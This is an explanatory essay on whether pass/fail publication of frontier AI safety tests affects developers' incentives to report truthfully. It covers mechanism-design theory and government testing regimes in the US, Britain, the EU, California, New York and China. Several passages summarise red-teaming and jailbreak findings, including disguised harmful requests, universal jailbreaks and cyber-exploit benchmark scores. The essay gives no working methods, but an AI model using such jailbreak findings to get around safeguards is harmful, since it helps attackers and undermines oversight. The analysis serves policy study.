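# Pass/fail publication of AI safety test results and developers' incentives to report truthfully

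## What developers report, what regulators publish, and what counts as truthful

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a small number of companies build them. A model that can help a bank's engineers find security holes can also help thieves find them, so governments have begun to ask for safety tests of such models. The companies know far more about the results than governments do, because they trained the models, ran the first tests, and keep the records of what went wrong. Regulators therefore depend on information from developers, who have products to sell.

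The regulator separately decides what to publish. It can release the test scores and its reasoning, or only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail". Publishing only the verdict could change developers' incentives and therefore what they report. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since 1960.

### From a developer's tests to the word "pass"

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer has finished training it and wants to sell it. The developer can test it in several ways, and the AI Safety Institute (2024), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes the main ones. Automated question sets are quick but shallow. In red-teaming, experts try to break the model's safeguards. Uplift studies compare how far people get on a harmful task using the model and using only ordinary tools such as web search. Agent tests measure what the model does when it can plan,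 browse and act by itself.

Heron's developer starts with 100 plain requests for help with a cyberattack, and Heron refuses 83. A red team then disguises the same requests as fiction or homework. Heron refuses only 61 of these, and one of the disguises works almost every time.

The developer now writes its *report*, which is everything it tells the regulator about the model, including scores, methods, known hazards and incidents. The regulator applies a *decision rule*, which maps reports and test results to decisions. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90 plain requests and 75 disguised ones to qualify for unrestricted release. If it refuses at least 80 and 50, the developer may sell it but must send the regulator monthly figures on misuse. If either number is lower, the developer can't release the model until the safeguards improve. Heron, at 83 and 61, goes on sale with the monthly reporting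 requirement, and the regulator adds one line to its public register, "Heron: pass".

That line is a *coarse result*, one published category for many different findings. It would be the same for a model that refused every request, and it doesn't show the monthly figures or how certain the finding is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, a group of government testing bodies, uses the same score as an example. For a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions) runs from 74 to 89, which includes Heron's pass mark of 80.

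Regulators can publish more or less than a pass/fail result. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the evidence. They warn that even the statement could create a false sense of security if people read it as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. A bare "pass" reveals more than the statement but less than the summary, and people are more likely to read it that way.

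### When truth is the best report

Economists would call the regulator's arrangement a *mechanism*. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field of mechanism design, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages, perhaps to a central office, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*). In Heron's case, the messages are developers' reports and the central office is the regulator.

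A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Say a painting is worth 100 to Ann. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes her result only if the highest rival bid is between 100 and 120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding 80 changes her result only if the highest rival bid is between 80 and 100, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Otherwise she gets the same result as if she had bid 100, so she can bid truthfully without guessing what her rivals will do.

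This property comes from the way the auction sets the price. Public knowledge of the rule is not enough to produce it, as the Academy's own example shows. Erika owns a piano that Peter may want. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade at the price halfway between. Both know the rule, but both gain by misstating their values. Erika writes a price above her value to raise the sale price, and Peter writes one below his to lower it. Suppose each value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If their bids are linear functions of their values, then at best they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both.

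Heron's rule is closer to the piano case than to the painting case. If the regulator takes reports at face value, every developer benefits from reporting a higher score, and the rule attaches no disadvantage to doing so. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, the Nobel organisation's page on the same work, describes this problem in environmental regulation, where companies have private information about what it costs them to cut emissions. To keep every company from claiming high costs, a regulator must hold those that do to a level of activity so low that only a company with high costs would accept it.

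### Opaque rules and coarse results

So far everyone has known the rule. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Robust Market Design with Opaque Announcements*, study what happens when they do not. In their model, an announcement gives a set of possible outcomes, Π(*R*), for every set of reports *R*. It is fully transparent if every Π(*R*) contains exactly one outcome, and *opaque* if at least one Π(*R*) contains two or more. A possible mechanism is any rule that always picks its outcome from the announced set. An announcement *guarantees* a property, such as strategy-proofness, only if every possible mechanism has it.

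If Heron's regulator had announced only that a model must have "adequate safeguards", a report of 83 and 61 could have led to any of the three decisions, and the developer would have had to guess which rule it faced.

Vagueness of this kind can give people a reason to misreport in a mechanism that would otherwise reward the truth. Google did not fully explain how it set price floors in its online advertising auctions, and it allegedly used advertisers' own bids to adjust them. A bidder whose high bid raises her own floor has a reason to bid low. Grigoryan and Möller quote a Google employee who conceded that one of the programs "makes the auction untruthful". Rules can also be left unstated without any intent to deceive. Boston's public schools did not state the order in which they filled reserved and open places, and officials may not have realised that the order affected who got in. Similarly,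 an AI regulator that has not yet encountered a truly dangerous model may be unable to announce its rule because it has not worked one out.

An opaque rule leaves developers uncertain before they report. A coarse result leaves the public uninformed after the regulator has decided. Either can occur without the other:

| | Detailed result | Coarse result |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule fully stated** | The regulator announces the marks of 90/75 and 80/50, and later publishes Heron's scores and the monthly-figures condition. | The regulator announces the same marks, and later publishes only "pass". |
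| **Opaque rule** | The regulator announces that models need "adequate safeguards", and later publishes Heron's scores and its reasons for the decision. | The regulator announces that models need "adequate safeguards", and later publishes only "pass". |

Grigoryan and Möller's impossibility theorem is about the difference between the rows. It is not an argument against a regulator that states its pass marks in full and then publishes only "pass" or "fail".

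Over several years, the two kinds of missing information can become hard to separate. Developers can work out from earlier detailed results how the regulator treats a score of 83, even if nobody announced it, but they learn very little from a series of results that say only "pass". A regulator can also give developers the full rule in confidence. The companies that report would then know exactly how the regulator would treat their scores, while the public would know neither the rule nor the scores.

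### The developer's other audiences

The regulator reads the whole report and decides whether Heron goes on sale. Customers and investors see only "pass" or "fail", so the developer loses no more business with a score of 83 than it would have with a 99. The published result leaves out the score, which the developer might have wanted to hide from them.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability only after it has verifiable evidence. The warning also gives a rival a hint of how far the laboratory's research has progressed. If evidence of the hazard predicts a strong enough competitive threat, the warning will sometimes lead the rival to bring forward its next investment, even though it also certifies a danger. Subsidizing reporting produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to trigger this acceleration.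 If the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, its voluntary warnings still reduce that risk, even after accounting for the rival's acceleration.

Courts can compel developers to disclose details that the public register leaves out. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports may become open to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with outside evaluators, which may make developers reluctant to share them. A lawyer for the victims of a cyberattack might then read the unpublished score of 61. Pass/fail publication therefore protects a developer from its market and in part from its rivals, but not from the regulator, and perhaps not much from a lawsuit.

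### Forms of untruth

The most obvious false report would be one that gave 91 refusals when there were 83. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), as archived by AGORA, forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Omission is harder to notice. Both scores can be correct while the report leaves out the disguise that works almost every time. A developer can also run five sets of disguised requests, get scores from 44 to 72, and report only the 72. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to show their systems in a good light in model cards, the documents that accompany a model. It uses the word "safetywashing" for disclosure that creates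 an appearance of safety without improving it. Developers can also be selective within a single test. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who see a developer's internal records will sometimes find that its tests used weak attacks or missed parts of the system, and so overstated how robust it was.

A developer may also not look very hard for problems. If Heron's red team had spent an afternoon testing instead of a month, it might never have found the disguise, and the report would still contain no false statements. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies assumptions that AI evaluations rely on, including comprehensive threat modelling (working out who could do harm, and how) and adequate elicitation (drawing out the most that the model can do). It concludes that many of these assumptions currently lack a good justification.

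The auction is a poor guide here because Ann knows what the painting is worth to her, while the developer has to spend money to learn what Heron can do and may prefer not to learn. Strategy-proofness removes the gain from misreporting what one knows, but it provides no reason to find out more. Lack of effort is also harder to prove than a lie, because a false score contradicts the test's log, and there is no log if nobody ran the test.

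Finally, developers can decline voluntary testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect good findings. Some agreements might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication, in which case the public would learn only that an unfavourable review had taken place. The published reports could therefore be misleading as a whole even if each one were accurate.

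### Why a regulator might publish little

Publishing the disguise that defeats Heron, or a test set that pairs questions about nerve agents with correct answers, would give readers instructions for misuse. The AAIMES Network's guide advises evaluators to keep both from the public, since publishing a jailbreak study (a study of ways around a model's safeguards) in full would provide a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

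Publishing test questions also makes the tests less useful. Public questions end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then mean little, and developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. The guide concludes that evaluators must hold back a large share of a test set to reduce the problem substantially. The AI Safety Institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential because developers who knew them could manipulate the results. It publishes only a selection of its findings, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. California's law similarly allows developers to redact their own published documents to protect, among other things, trade secrets and cybersecurity. Charnock and colleagues expect detailed reports to make some developers less willing to take part in testing when they can refuse.

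Most of these reasons justify withholding particular details, but they are weak reasons for publishing only a one-word verdict. Nobody can rebuild the disguise from the number 61, although it could help an attacker choose among models and would be useful to a competitor. The default in the AAIMES Network's guide is maximum transparency. The guide recommends that evaluators publish their methods, uncertainties and limitations where they safely can, and send the dangerous material to governments and developers under controls.

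People may also mistake a verdict for a warranty. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. It can decline to give a verdict because it has no power over releases. A regulator that can block a release, however, gives a verdict whenever it lets one go ahead.

There are three positions on whether developers will still report truthfully when the public sees only "pass" or "fail". One is that only a fully public decision rule guarantees truthful reports, because a developer that has to guess at the rule may do better with a false report. Another is that coarse results make developers more candid, because an unflattering detail harms them less when only the regulator sees it. The third is that checks and penalties matter more than publication, because a developer will tell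 the truth if it expects to be caught and penalized for lying.

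## What governments publish about their tests of frontier AI

Heron's register entry is fictional, and as of December 2026 no government publishes an exact equivalent for a real frontier model. The closest is a Chinese list of generative AI services that the authorities have approved for public use. The United States publishes long reports on some models and nothing on others. Britain often pools its results, the European Union collects confidential reports, and California makes developers publish safety documents. The benefit a developer could get from a false report also depends on who runs the tests, whether the developer knows the rule, and the consequences of a bad result and of lying.

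### The American threshold

The United States does not generally require developers to get safety approval before they release a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on one danger, the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for that ability and set a threshold. A model that meets the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director determines which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

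The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned early release to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also rules out reading this section as creating a mandatory licence, permit or clearance.

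"Covered" is therefore a coarse category, but it isn't a "fail", because a developer can still sell a covered model. It also describes how much a model can do, whereas Heron's two scores describe how often Heron refuses. Heron's developer is tempted to overstate its scores, while a developer that wants to avoid a month's wait is tempted to understate what its model can do. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

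The order sets no penalty for a false report. A general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly tell the government something materially false, but a developer that never asks for a determination makes no statement that the statute could cover.

Officials finished the framework for this procedure by their 1 August deadline but did not release it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, that the framework was neither classified nor public, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this preview largely left out open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration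 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

Some developers know more about the rule than others. The three companies that saw the draft know at least the planned procedure, and the government can also tell them the threshold, while a small developer has to guess at both.

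The order is also a poor guide to what the government does when it is worried about a model. In the clearest case, described in AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the government barred people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos, a version without safeguards that Anthropic offered to selected organisations. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from everyone else, so it suspended access for all users. The newsletter attributes the restrictions, which the government had lifted by 30 June, to a jailbreak that Anthropic has since dealt with. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and DW reported that the company agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

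The administration in effect took a model off the market ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak in its own model can't tell from the order whether officials would ask for a fix or suspend the model. A suspension is expensive enough to make a developer hesitate to report the jailbreak.

### What the June halt covered

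The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's civilian testing body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

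CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let CAISI examine models before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the web section describing the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

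On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Accounts differ on what the instruction covered. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause in public reports on model reviews while the government put the new order into effect. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a stop to reports on the capabilities of leading models. Senator Ted Budd took it to cover the centre's findings on frontier models in general, and in *CAISI Letter* (2026) he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". By November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

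That last description is too broad, because NIST's list of the centre's work includes three assessments from after the reported halt. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. A joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed on 23 July. The third assessment covered Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and came after that model's release in mid-August. The list also includes new guidance on testing methods, which is open for comment into February 2027.

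All three models are Chinese, so either the halt never applied to Chinese models or officials relaxed it for them within six weeks. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the terms of the instruction remain unclear. In practice, American developers give CAISI their models before release, and the public gets no report on what it found.

The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the full model reports the centre had published as CAISI mostly covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in reports from September 2025 and May 2026. The best-known detailed government reports on American models date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

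CAISI's reports on Chinese models still include American models for comparison. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do. A month after the reported halt, the public could still read named American models' scores on a highly sensitive subject.

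The report on GLM-5.2 also shows what a one-word verdict would leave out. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step as an agent. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested but much more often than American ones. Whether the model passes depends on which of these results the regulator cares about most.

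CAISI sets developers' own claims beside its results, and the comparison shows examples of the selective reporting described in the previous section. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put the lag at eight months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the ones in its technical report, while CAISI fixed its set before it saw the results and included some that are not public. DeepSeek does not seem to have invented its numbers, since CAISI reproduced its score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

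The difference in treatment is consistent with the view that coarse results encourage candour, but national rivalry would produce the same pattern. CAISI can download the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on its own servers, so it needs nothing from those companies and risks nothing by embarrassing them. American developers supply unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. However, Budd praised the DeepSeek reports because they help businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", and nobody in the administration has linked the silence about American models to candour.

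Decisions about what to publish have also moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a news report that three senior officials of the centre are to move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

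### Pooled results in Britain

The AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. It declines to certify the models, so developers have no British pass mark to aim for, and no penalty applies specifically to misleading the institute.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models and mostly withheld their names. The institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Readers can see that some developers' safeguards are much stronger than others', but they can't tell which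 developers these are.

A pooled report gives scores without identifying the models, whereas Heron's "pass" names the model but leaves out its scores. Pooling lets a developer cooperate with the institute without fear of losing customers over a weak result, and outsiders still learn how the technology is developing. But a developer with strong safeguards gets no public credit for them.

UK AISI is more direct about models whose weights anyone can download, and has published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by name. The joint American and British report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), mixes the two approaches. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5 steps on average. Two of the closed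 models that the institutes had tested earlier, which the text doesn't identify, finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

Such detail also lets readers check the testers' work. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 24 per cent in the Kimi report and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment from the same month. The gap is small and could reflect different set-ups, but readers could not have noticed it if both results had been published only as "fail".

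### Confidential reports in Europe and the American states

The European Union gets its information from developers' written reports. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

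The model report contains much more detail than anything the public sees. In it, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe the evaluations and their results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the scores for themselves. The code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and developers can remove commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it has no official verdict to publish.

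There is also no official pass mark. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the AI Office judges whether these are good enough. A developer therefore knows what it must report but not exactly which findings would prompt the office to act. In response to such findings, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require further safeguards and, as a last resort, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

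Of all these systems, the European one allows the largest fines. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

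California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than a set amount of computation must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developers write these documents themselves, and no official grades them.

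Developers give some other information only to the state of California. They must report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before selling it. The law exempts the incident reports and summaries from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, anonymised and aggregated, which will be more like the British trends report than a register of pass/fail verdicts.

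SB 53 also lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement that the law forbids. That penalty would be trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion, unless there were many violations or the lawsuit itself did more damage than the fine.

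New York's RAISE Act is similar. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### China's list of approved services

Companies in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures for generative AI services have required this since August 2023. The regulator publishes the name of each registered service, with its company, province and date. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. It doesn't include scores or failures, so a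 missing service may have failed, may still be waiting or may never have applied.

Unlike Heron's regulator, the Chinese authorities let developers grade much of their own testing. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, set out how a company should assess itself or have a third party do it. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. It also keeps one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. People must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items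 of training data and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the 2024 document in November 2025.

China publishes numerical pass marks, but the only result it publishes is a name on the register. The rule for passing is less clear than the pass marks suggest, because the regulator's officials also test models themselves and may be able to fail them on other grounds. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of one AI company who said that it had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to do, adjusted its model and passed months later.

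What the tests cover also limits the comparison. The 31 risks include discrimination, commercial violations and content that offends "core socialist values", and political content gets a good deal of attention. The public learns little from a pass about whether a model could help someone break into a bank.

China's fines for false reporting are small by European standards. The same services must also file their algorithms in a parallel process, and a company that submits false materials there loses its registration and, in serious cases, pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Losing the right to offer the service would hurt the company far more than the fine.

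China also has tests that come closer to the concerns of Western regulators. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and sorted them by level of risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that 13 were rated medium risk or below, and that the academy anonymised most of its reported results. Readers therefore know how many models fell into each category, but in most cases not which ones.

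### The systems side by side

| System | Who produces the evidence | Do developers know the rule? | What the public sees | What follows from a bad result | Cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, Order 14409** | The government, with access that developers grant voluntarily | Partly; three companies saw a draft, and the thresholds are classified | No framework and no thresholds | Up to 30 days' voluntary government access; separately, a suspension in June 2026 | None in the order; general law on false statements |
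| **US, CAISI** | CAISI's own tests | No pass mark exists | Detailed reports on Chinese models; American models mainly as comparisons | No formal consequence | None specific to the tests |
| **Britain** | The AI Security Institute's own tests | No pass mark exists | Pooled trends, and detailed results for some named models | No formal consequence | None specific to the tests |
| **European Union** | Developers, with some outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | They know what to report, but there is no numerical mark | Summaries where necessary | Demands for information or safeguards; restriction or withdrawal | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
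| **California** | Developers | They write their own frameworks | Frameworks and risk summaries; aggregated incident reports from 2027 | No approval to lose; penalties for breaking their own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, from 2027** | Developers | They write their own frameworks | Published frameworks | No approval to lose; state oversight | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
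| **China, registry** | Developers or third parties, plus official tests | Numerical marks are public; official tests are less clear | Names of approved services only | No permission to offer the service to the public | Loss of registration; fines of up to 100,000 yuan under the parallel algorithm rules |

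## The case that only a fully public rule guarantees truthful reports

In most of these systems, developers report without knowing exactly how the regulator will respond. The regulator can still tell them that reporting truthfully is their best strategy. School authorities give families similar advice when they assign places. In its admissions guide for 2024, New York City asks families to list programmes in their true order of preference because "There is no better strategy!"

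Grigoryan and Möller conclude that participants can rely on an assurance like this only if the announced rule determines every outcome and rewards truthful reports. The assurance itself adds nothing, since an authority could give it under any rule. They later reissued the paper as a discussion paper with the same results in its abstract (Grigoryan and Möller, 2025).

### One vague phrase

Suppose a regulator can allow a new model's release with required safeguards (S), delay the release (D), or allow unrestricted release (U). Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both like S best because their customers trust a product more when the regulator has insisted on safeguards. Alder fears lawsuits and would rather wait than sell without safeguards, so it ranks the outcomes S, D, U. Birch needs revenue this year and would rather sell without safeguards than wait, so it ranks them S, U, D.

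The regulator deals with each developer separately and can't observe its ranking, so it asks the developer to report it. The regulator announces that a developer with Birch's ranking will get U and one with Alder's ranking will get "S or D".

If the regulator always reads "S or D" as D, both companies do best by telling the truth. Alder gets D, which it prefers to the U it would get from a false report. Birch gets U, which it prefers to the D it would get from a false report. But if the regulator reads the phrase as S, Birch can claim to have Alder's ranking and get S, its favourite, instead of U. Whether Birch should be honest therefore depends on how the regulator reads the phrase, which the announcement doesn't specify.

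The announcement is therefore consistent with two mechanisms, one for each reading of "S or D", and it would guarantee strategy-proofness only if both were strategy-proof.

Grigoryan and Möller's general result also requires that participants could have enough different rankings. They call a collection of rankings *rich* if, for any ranking a participant might have and any outcome *x* that it places above some other outcome, the participant might also have a different ranking that places *x* above all the same outcomes. This excludes trivial cases, such as one where a participant could have only one ranking and so would have no false ranking to report.

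Alder's and Birch's rankings alone don't meet this condition. Alder ranks D above U, so the condition requires another ranking that also puts D above U, and Birch's doesn't. With three outcomes and no ties, the condition holds only if developers can have any of the six possible rankings. The example still works in that case if the regulator gives each developer whichever of D and U it ranks higher, except that a developer with Alder's ranking still gets "S or D".

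| Developer's ranking, best first | Outcome if "S or D" means D | Outcome if "S or D" means S |
|---|---|---|
| S, D, U (Alder) | D | S |
| S, U, D (Birch) | U | U |
| D, S, U | D | D |
| D, U, S | D | D |
| U, S, D | U | U |
| U, D, S | U | U |

In the middle column, no developer can gain by reporting another row's ranking. In the last column only Birch can, by reporting Alder's.

### The theorem and its proof

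Grigoryan and Möller's Theorem 1 covers any number of participants and any set of at least three outcomes, if the possible rankings are rich and, for any two outcomes, at least one participant prefers one to the other. Under those conditions, an announcement guarantees strategy-proofness if and only if it is fully transparent and the single mechanism it describes is strategy-proof.

One direction is immediate, because a fully transparent announcement has only one possible mechanism. For the other direction, they show that every opaque announcement has at least one possible mechanism that rewards a false report:

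1. If the announcement is opaque, then for some set of reports *R* it allows two different outcomes, *x* and *y*. Some participant *i* prefers one of them, say *x*.
2. Construct two possible mechanisms, φ and φ′. For the reports *R*, φ picks *x* and φ′ picks *y*. For all other reports they pick the same outcome as each other.
3. If φ′ is not strategy-proof, the guarantee has already failed. So suppose that φ′ is strategy-proof.
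4. By richness, *i* could have a different ranking in which *x* still beats everything it beat before. Let *R*′ be the same reports as *R*, except that *i* now reports this new ranking.
5. Under φ′, a participant with the old ranking gets *y* by telling the truth. Since φ′ is strategy-proof, that participant can't do better by reporting the new ranking, so φ′(*R*′) is no better than *y* in the old ranking and is therefore worse than *x*. It must also be worse than *x* in the new ranking, because *x* still beats everything it beat before.
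6. For the reports *R*′, φ picks the same outcome as φ′. So under φ, a participant who truly has the new ranking gets something worse than *x* by telling the truth, and gets *x* by reporting the old ranking. φ is not strategy-proof.

In the example, *x* is S, *y* is D, Alder has the old ranking, and Birch has the new one. Birch makes the false report in the last step.

This proof requires only one unclear case. If a regulator clears up all but one of a thousand unclear cases, its rule becomes much easier to follow, but it still can't guarantee that truthful reporting is always best for developers.

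The proof also shows that the failure is limited. If two possible mechanisms differ only in one unclear case, and some participant cares how that case is decided, at most one of them is strategy-proof. One may well be, and the regulator may be using it. A regulator that always reads "S or D" as D has a strategy-proof mechanism, but Birch can't learn that from the announcement.

### Properties that survive opacity

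Grigoryan and Möller prove that in some settings an opaque announcement can guarantee two other properties. The first, *weak Maskin monotonicity*, applies when a developer's ranking of outcomes changes but the outcome it was getting still ranks above everything it used to rank above. The developer must then get an outcome it now likes at least as much as the old one.

With three outcomes, the construction amounts to a regulator that never allows unrestricted release. The announced rule gives each developer whichever of S and D the developer ranks higher, except that a developer with the ranking U, S, D gets "S or D". The rule is monotonic whether the regulator reads that phrase as S or as D. But if the regulator reads it as D, a developer with that ranking can report S, U, D and get S, which it prefers, so the announcement doesn't give every developer a reason to be honest.

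The second property is *non-bossiness*, which means no participant can help or harm another by changing its report unless it also helps or harms itself. An authority can guarantee this by limiting every decision to the same two outcomes, chosen so that nobody is indifferent between them. Any report that changes the outcome then affects everyone, including the participant who made it. Under a non-bossy rule, a developer couldn't use its report to delay a rival while its own position stayed the same, though it might still lie to improve its own position.

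### When the decision itself is pass or fail

The theorem doesn't apply to a regulator that can make only two decisions. The richness condition requires a second ranking that puts "pass" above "fail", but there is only one such ranking.

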